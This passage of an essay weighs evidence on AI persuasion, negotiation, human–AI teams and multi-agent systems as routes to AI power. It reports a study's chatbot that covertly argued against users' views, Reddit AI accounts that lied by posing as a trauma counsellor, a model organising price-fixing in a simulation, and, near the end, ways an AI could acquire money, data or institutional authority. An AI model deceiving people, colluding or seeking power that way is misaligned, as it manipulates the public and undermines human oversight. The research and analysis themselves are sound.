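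In Bostrom's terms, this is an advantage of speed rather than quality, since the limited AI was as good as some of the world's best debaters but no better. The advantage may also be hard to extend. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims from 12 to 37 was associated with a gain of about four points. If the pattern continued, gaining another four points would take more than a hundred claims, and most readers would probably stop reading before the end.

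Speech might remove much of the difference. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a person can say 294 words in about two minutes, and an AI can't usefully talk much faster than its listener can follow. The experiments used only text, so they don't show whether an AI or a person would be more persuasive in a doorstep conversation.

### Why earlier studies found a tie

Six months earlier, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) had found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The difference was 0.02 as measured by Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

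This average combines very different comparisons. Seven of its twelve estimates are for one-off written messages rather than conversations, and five are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. Nearly half the participants come from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which compared chatbots with recorded videos and campaign advertisements rather than with a person who could reply. The tie is therefore a fair summary of older systems but doesn't contradict the results from 2026.

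A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 tested whether AI could persuade voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of advertisements in the previous two presidential elections.

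The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and larger still in a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. People probably had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI persuades best on questions voters have thought about least, which include most details of government but not the choice of president.

Vargiu and Nai also discuss a study in *Science* that tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. A tenfold increase in a model's computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while training it specifically to persuade could make it up to 50% more effective. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Many people had expected such tailoring to be AI's main advantage.

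### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

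AI can also get people to take small political actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The study did not compare the AI models with human persuaders.

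The methods that changed the most minds differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Making many claims may help a campaign persuade people, but it needs other methods to get its supporters to act.

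### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Read literally, that prediction has survived, because changing an opinion or making a small donation is not much of a sacrifice.

The reasoning behind it has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trained people to persuade about as well as possible, but champion debaters moved opinions by about 8 points, while AI moved them by about 13. They could reply that slow typing is one of the minor human weaknesses they weren't sure whether to count. This reply has some force because AI and humans tied when the AI was slowed to human speed, although a real campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down.

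A proper test would have AI and trained persuaders ask people for something costly, such as donating a week's wages to a cause they dislike. Few ethics committees would approve it, so the best evidence may eventually come from fraud cases.

### Getting people to listen

Participants in all these experiments have already agreed to have a conversation, usually for money, so the experiments measure only how likely a conversation is to gain a vote. A campaign also has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If it contacts *N* voters, a share *c* of them talk to the chatbot, and each conversation has a chance *e* of gaining a vote, the campaign can expect to gain *N* × *c* × *e* votes.

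Very few people respond to advertisements inviting them to talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues ran Meta advertisements offering people $1 to do so, and of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that gaining a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that chatbots are as effective in real life as in an experiment, but that advertisements are only 1% as effective, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave. With the experts' median figure of 14%, gaining a vote with advertisements costs about $7, less than with a chatbot.

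A chatbot that people use every day already has an audience to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, it began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit the conversation, for example after a question about personal finances.

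After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations among users who had until then had an ordinary chatbot. Velez and colleagues estimate that these effects would shift a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the users in the secret group, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page. But this can't explain most of the difference, because if the secret persuasion affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was still about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034/0.6), only a sixth of the effect of the open argument. The hints were also weak, since the chatbot could make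 its case only once in a session and in passing. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to argue more openly, which its users would be more likely to notice.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

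Fading matters less in an election, because a campaign can hold its conversations in the final week. But a government that needs public support for a reform over several years would have to keep talking to people, and researchers don't yet know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Rivals can also make a chatbot less persuasive by casting doubt on it instead of answering its arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings about AI reduced its persuasive effect by about 48% across two experiments with 3,208 people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct people's mistaken beliefs about economic policy. The corrections had 28% less effect when a short message first told people that the model was biased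 against their party. In both studies, at least half the effect remained.

### What happened in real campaigns

American campaigns tried using AI chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots as another way to make people feel listened to. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, reaching far more voters than staff and volunteers can. In one campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

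A company that sells the service gave higher figures in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026), saying that 5% to 10% of people reply. But it also said it had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. The two rates may differ because the company texts each voter several times.

If a campaign texts a million people, 1.7% reply, and each conversation with its chatbot has a generous 10% chance of gaining a vote, the campaign gains 1,700 votes. Campaign texts without AI raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in 2018, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*. At that rate, a million reminders would bring out 2,500 extra voters, so a campaign that sent them only to its own supporters might gain more votes from reminders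 than from the chatbot.

Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Democrats beat their polling by about four points in important races. This is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because advertisements aren't interactive, polls are wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the spending. It does count against the idea that anyone who can afford AI can win an election.

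The main evidence on the other side comes from Reddit, where researchers from Zurich secretly had AI accounts join a forum whose members invite others to change their minds. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users. The AI also lied, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch points out that anyone planning to misuse AI would let it lie too, so laboratory studies with ethical rules may underestimate what it can do. However, the forum's members were unusually willing to listen, so finding an audience remains a problem.

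Small effects can still matter in a close election. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency. A chatbot that gained Al Gore 1,700 votes there would have changed the result, though so would many other things, including better-designed ballot papers.

### Bargaining and planning

Persuasion experiments leave out negotiation, which is a large part of politics. The person being persuaded isn't trying to win anything, whereas both sides in a negotiation are, and the result depends heavily on what each could get elsewhere.

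Suppose two parties are dividing ten ministries in a coalition government. Party A could get four by joining with someone else, and party B could get two, so an agreement between them leaves four more to share. If they bargain equally well, each takes half of those, and A gets six while B gets four. With a highly skilled AI negotiator, B might take three of the four and finish with five. But B would also finish with five without bargaining any better if another partner offered it four, because A and B would then split the remaining two equally. A test of negotiating skill therefore has to give both sides the same alternatives, which they rarely have in real politics.

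Early tests of language models gave mixed results. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes a 2024 study with 35 negotiation tasks, in which GPT-4 did well overall but struggled with subjective judgement and adapting its strategy. In NegotiationArena, another 2024 study, models got about 20% more from a standard GPT-4 opponent by pretending to be desperate. This gain may reflect GPT-4's susceptibility to the tactic more than what works when bargaining with people.

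The board game Diplomacy combines bargaining with planning. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their orders together, and no rule makes them keep their promises. In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game at a high human level. One part of it predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

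Cicero's success seems to have come more from planning than from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) analysed the messages from about two dozen more games it played against people. Cicero usually won, but the people were better at deceiving and persuading. This is almost the reverse of the persuasion experiments, where AI wins by producing more words.

Newer tests use general models rather than systems built for Diplomacy, as Cicero was. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had 16 general models play France in 20 games each. A model's score depends on how long it survives, how many key territories it holds and how soon it wins. Fairly small models could finish and win a game for about $1. This is progress, since Cicero needed special training on tens of thousands of human games. But the scores only compare models with one another, and all 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so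 the results don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would do against an experienced player.

Playing Diplomacy, even at champion level, is easier than leading a political party, because the map and rules never change and the game ends within hours or days. Barak and Edelman's doubts about long-range strategy apply to plans that take years, and none of these tests cover such plans.

### What argument can't supply

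A coalition lasts only while its members expect to gain more from staying than from leaving. Suppose a party would gain as much from breaking a promise now as from three more years of cooperation. If the partnership has a 10% chance of ending each year anyway, the party can expect nine more years of it and does better to keep the promise. At 50%, it can expect only one more year and does better to break the promise.

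An AI system would have difficulty making credible deals in its own name, because developers replace their models every few months and the next version may not honour what the last one offered. Voters can't remove a model from office and courts can't fine it, so its promises are only as reliable as those of the people or company behind it. The nearest example of a coalition in the evidence so far is the price-fixing agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 organised among rival models in a simulated vending business.

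Political office gives people powers that persuasion cannot replace. A member of parliament who persuades nobody still has a vote, and a minister can sign an order that even the cleverest adviser can only draft. An AI system can use these powers only through a person. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood for parliament as "AI Steve", promised to follow the wishes that voters gave to his chatbot, and received 179 votes. In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the decree made Rama responsible for it.

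An adviser with no formal power can have great influence if the person in office trusts it. That trust is hard to win by argument alone, because people have less reason to believe an adviser they know can argue well for anything. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes penalties for campaigns that contact voters through AI instead of people. Yet Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI, so people may dislike being contacted by an AI and still be persuaded by what it writes.

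Hackenburg and colleagues matched strangers with strangers, and they note that AI might not beat a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts. Politicians spend years building such relationships. Most adults have never built one with anyone in power and don't hold office, so lacking these advantages hurts AI much more against a senator than against a typical voter. Linch puts AI's overall ability to influence people between that of the median person and the median professional, well below the laboratory results, because its real-world effects have been so hard to find.

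## Whether people with tools and institutions can keep up

A senator facing an AI system has a staff, a party, a budget and AI systems of her own. Tests that pit an AI system against one unaided person may therefore overstate what it could win, as critics argue.

### Choosing a fairer opponent

The simplest way for people to keep up is to use the same AI, which follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI makes its users more powerful. But people need access to the system and enough money to run it. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, with a model that nobody outside the company could use. Its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in the process, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). At Claude Opus 4.7's price of $25 per million output tokens, the output alone would have cost about $3.25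 million.

Equal access to these systems might not help people much either. A person who follows all of her system's advice should do as well as a rival who does the same, but then the machine is doing the outsmarting. The objection that people with tools can keep up is stronger if she adds something the machine lacks.

Weyl, who regards companies and democracies as superintelligences, emphasises what people achieve together. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* gives his example of Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Companies told workers about selected parts of the wider production process, which helped the workers improve their own step. Weyl also thinks groups depend on common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. He thinks AI is less useful when engineers separate it from people, because it then isn't part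 of this process.

This is a good reason to doubt that one clever machine could easily replace a large firm, but it doesn't show that the firm's members have to be human. As Weyl says, a carmaker can't teach every worker everything about the car, so it has to guess which information matters most. Copies of a model could all search the same complete records, so a wrong guess would do less harm.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that a person with narrow but powerful software can already do much of what people fear from a superintelligence. He calls such software a "savant" and includes both pocket calculators and programs that predict protein shapes. He also distinguishes the mind that makes decisions from the systems through which it acts. His example is Stalin, who was not superintelligent but controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and who could not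 have killed a million people in Switzerland. Sotos adds that savants must come before superintelligence, because a system can't excel in every field until some software excels in each one.

His argument is about catastrophe, where the arithmetic supports it. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year, civilisation has a median remaining lifespan of 231 years, and adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens that by only 28 days. But in a contest among 3,000 equally good traders, a newcomer who is slightly better and much faster can take a large share of everyone's profits. A person with ten savants also has to combine their results herself, which a general system might do better.

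### Ismail's theorem

A mathematical form of the objection comes from Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, an early version of *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*. Under Ismail's definition, an AI isn't superhuman if a human player outperforms it in even one game or if its strategy in any game is below average. The players swap roles so that neither benefits from going first. Ismail argues that no superhuman AI can exist under three assumptions:

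- **Access:** the human can read the AI's program and so knows its strategy.
- **Rationality:** she chooses the reply that earns her the most against that strategy.
- **Freedom of the Mind:** the AI can't make a digital copy of her brain, so it can't always predict what she will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue, and the prize grows each turn. Suppose there are ten turns. A player who stops on turn *t* gets £(*t* + 1), and the other gets £(*t* − 1). If nobody stops, the first player gets £12 and the second £10.

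On turn ten, the second player gets £11 by stopping and £10 by continuing, so she should stop. The first player, expecting this, should stop on turn nine to get £10 instead of £9. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop on turn one, taking £2 and leaving the other with nothing. In experiments, people usually continue for several turns and earn much more.

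If the AI stops on the first turn more than 75% of the time, it earns less than 0.75 × £2 + 0.25 × £12 = £4.50 when it goes first. Ismail counts this as below average, so the AI isn't superhuman. If it stops there less often, the human can read its program and stop just before it does. For example, if the AI plans to stop on turn seven, she stops on turn six and gets £7 while the AI gets £5. She can do the same after they swap roles, so she outperforms it.

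This last step is less certain if the AI acts at random, because the human's best reply maximises her own winnings rather than her lead over the AI. With these prizes, if the AI had a 60% chance of stopping on each of its turns, she would earn most by continuing until her last turn, and the AI would nearly always stop first. But the AI would average less than £4 a game, so experts would probably still judge its strategy below average.

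The assumption most likely to fail is that the human has access to the AI's strategy. Leading developers keep their models' weights secret, and even with the weights, nobody could read a strategy from a trillion numbers. To predict the AI's moves, a rival would have to run the same model on the same information, including its private instructions. Ismail accepts that without access the human has to guess the AI's strategy and may guess wrongly. The assumption that the human is rational is also doubtful. A chess player with the code of the best program can copy its moves but still can't work out how to beat it.

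The definition is also very strict, because an AI that does worse than the human in one game doesn't meet it, even if it beats nearly everyone at everything else.

### When a person helps the machine

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3, because the machines removed much of his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than skill at chess.

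In chess, human help remained useful to computers until about 2013, roughly fifteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers, nearly every game is now a draw.

Researchers have since tested human–AI teams in many other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. The results are differences measured in standard deviations.

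| How people with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.35 means the team would beat its better member working alone only about 40% of the time. This figure is less certain than the gain over people alone, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for that analysis, with only small human checks.

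In the 2024 analysis, the result depended mainly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. One study found both patterns with the same set-up. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

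On a yes-or-no question, overruling an AI improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where someone overrules it. That condition gets harder to meet as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a person overrules it in five of 100 cases, including the one it got wrong. She corrects one error and introduces four, so accuracy falls to 96%.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, found a similar loss in medicine when they reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible skin cancers. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. AI help closed 14% to 43% of the gap between clinicians and the AI on X-rays, and 68% to 80% on skin cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites evidence that people give too little weight to AI advice when it is right.

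On a programming benchmark that Khosravi and Huo also discuss, the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tests, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Its designers built the benchmark to study collaboration, so the results show that people and AI can make up for each other's weaknesses, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. But in a randomised trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers knew their projects very well, and those tools were much weaker than today's.

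Better ways of working together might improve these results. In most of the experiments, both the person and the AI attempted the whole decision, and the person had the final say. The 2026 analysis found better results where they did different parts of the work, although researchers haven't yet shown that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that people in most of the studies were never told whether their decisions had been right. Teams seemed to do somewhat better when people were told, which makes sense because people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never see the outcomes.

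People can also slow a system down without changing its decisions. If an agent makes one decision a second and a person takes a minute to check each one, the work takes sixty times as long. A trader competing on speed can't accept that delay. A bank might still accept slower and slightly worse loan decisions if the person checking them would notice the one loan that could ruin it. Average accuracy barely reflects that benefit.

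### Organisations made of copies

AI systems can form organisations too. Hardware could already support millions of copies. The largest well-documented team solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

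People at OpenAI managed this workforce. They chose the problems and asked some groups to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff gave this solution to agents they moved from other projects to Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the mathematicians' direction. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the team with a smaller one that had the same number of tokens, so it is unclear how much the team's size mattered.

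In smaller experiments, adding agents often makes results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. An agent working alone has the whole history of its work, but a team has to condense that history into messages, which use up part of the budget and leave out details.

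It also matters whether team members check each other's work. By Kim and colleagues' measure, mistakes multiplied by 17.2 in teams whose agents worked independently, but by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. These are only tendencies, since the statistical model behind them explains about 37% of the variation in results.

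Even two agents can struggle to share what they know. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested 11 models in pairs, giving each agent different information about the same problem. The pairs did worse than the best a single agent could achieve, and their failures began when agents made up facts that neither had stated.

Larger teams have more relationships to manage. If every member of a team of *n* talks to every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and about 50 million for 10,000. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, far too few for every pair to have a private conversation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its name from Fred Brooks's book about software projects, in which he warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. The paper found that efficiency rose as agents joined a team and then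 fell as coordination overhead grew, although structured ways of working reduced that overhead.

The best size for a team of AI agents is hard to measure. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an older model's score on abstract algebra rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so the fall was four questions and could easily be due to chance.

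Another problem is that extra agents may add little new evidence. If the errors of *N* agents all have a correlation *ρ* with one another, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 agents are worth slightly less than ten independent ones, and no number of additional agents can raise this above ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether a team has such a ceiling. Its title refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling.

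Agents can also lose independence by influencing one another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes agents that had to choose between two meaningless options and began to agree, even though they received no reward for it. This could help copies keep to a common plan, but it would make a vote among them less informative.

Agents do especially badly when they have to organise themselves from scratch. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) placed teams in a simulated world where they had to gather resources, develop technology and build things together. The teams earned only about 6% of the available score, and larger models weren't consistently better. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) discusses a more encouraging experiment, in which some agents became explorers, builders or maintainers without being assigned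 these roles. Contact between agents helped most when they had to build up and maintain a shared technology, and less when they had to find one outstanding object.

Mathematics may suit large teams of agents because any agent can check another's result, so one good idea can make up for thousands of failures. But running a company requires its departments to make consistent decisions every day. Agents may coordinate better once developers train them to, and Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) includes an example in which training agents to communicate cost about $50. Human teams also lose time in meetings and repeat one another's mistakes, but these experiments don't compare human teams with the agents.

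### What intelligence doesn't replace

Even a perfectly coordinated team of agents would start without most of what a bank has: capital, a licence, buildings and decades of customer records. However clever the team was, it would have to acquire these things or persuade someone to hand them over.

Earning the money could take a long time. At the Medallion fund's average return of 66% a year before fees, $10,000 would take about 23 years to become $1 billion, and longer if larger trades reduced the returns. Receiving money is much faster. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following. Software can control cryptocurrency without a bank account, because whoever has the secret key can spend it. But the person who runs the software usually controls the key too.

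Legal rights are harder for an AI to acquire. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that an AI system can't be named as the inventor on a patent. But a company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and its directors can follow an AI's advice on all of these. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws might allow a firm to continue with no human members, under an agreement that requires it to follow decisions made by software. It is far from certain that courts would accept this.

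An AI system would need time as well as permission to control things in the physical world. Sotos points out that even a brilliant plan may need objects that nobody has made yet, which gives people a chance to intervene. An AI system can hire people or operate machines over the internet, but it depends on a data centre that someone else can switch off.

Private information is probably the easiest of the four for an AI to get, because firms have to share it for an agent to be useful. An agent that negotiates with suppliers needs the old contracts, and one that manages staff needs their records. A model that could learn from a thousand companies' files might know more about an industry than any company in it, although contracts and separate copies of the model normally keep those files apart. A system could break into computers to steal information, but if its owners or the victims found out,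 it could lose the access it already had.

In most cases, the quickest way for an AI to gain an institution's power is for the institution to delegate it. Andon Labs did this on a small scale at a San Francisco shop, where Claude manages human staff. A shop's owner can take that authority back, but this is harder for a company whose employees no longer know how to do the work, or whose competitors will move faster if it returns decisions to people.
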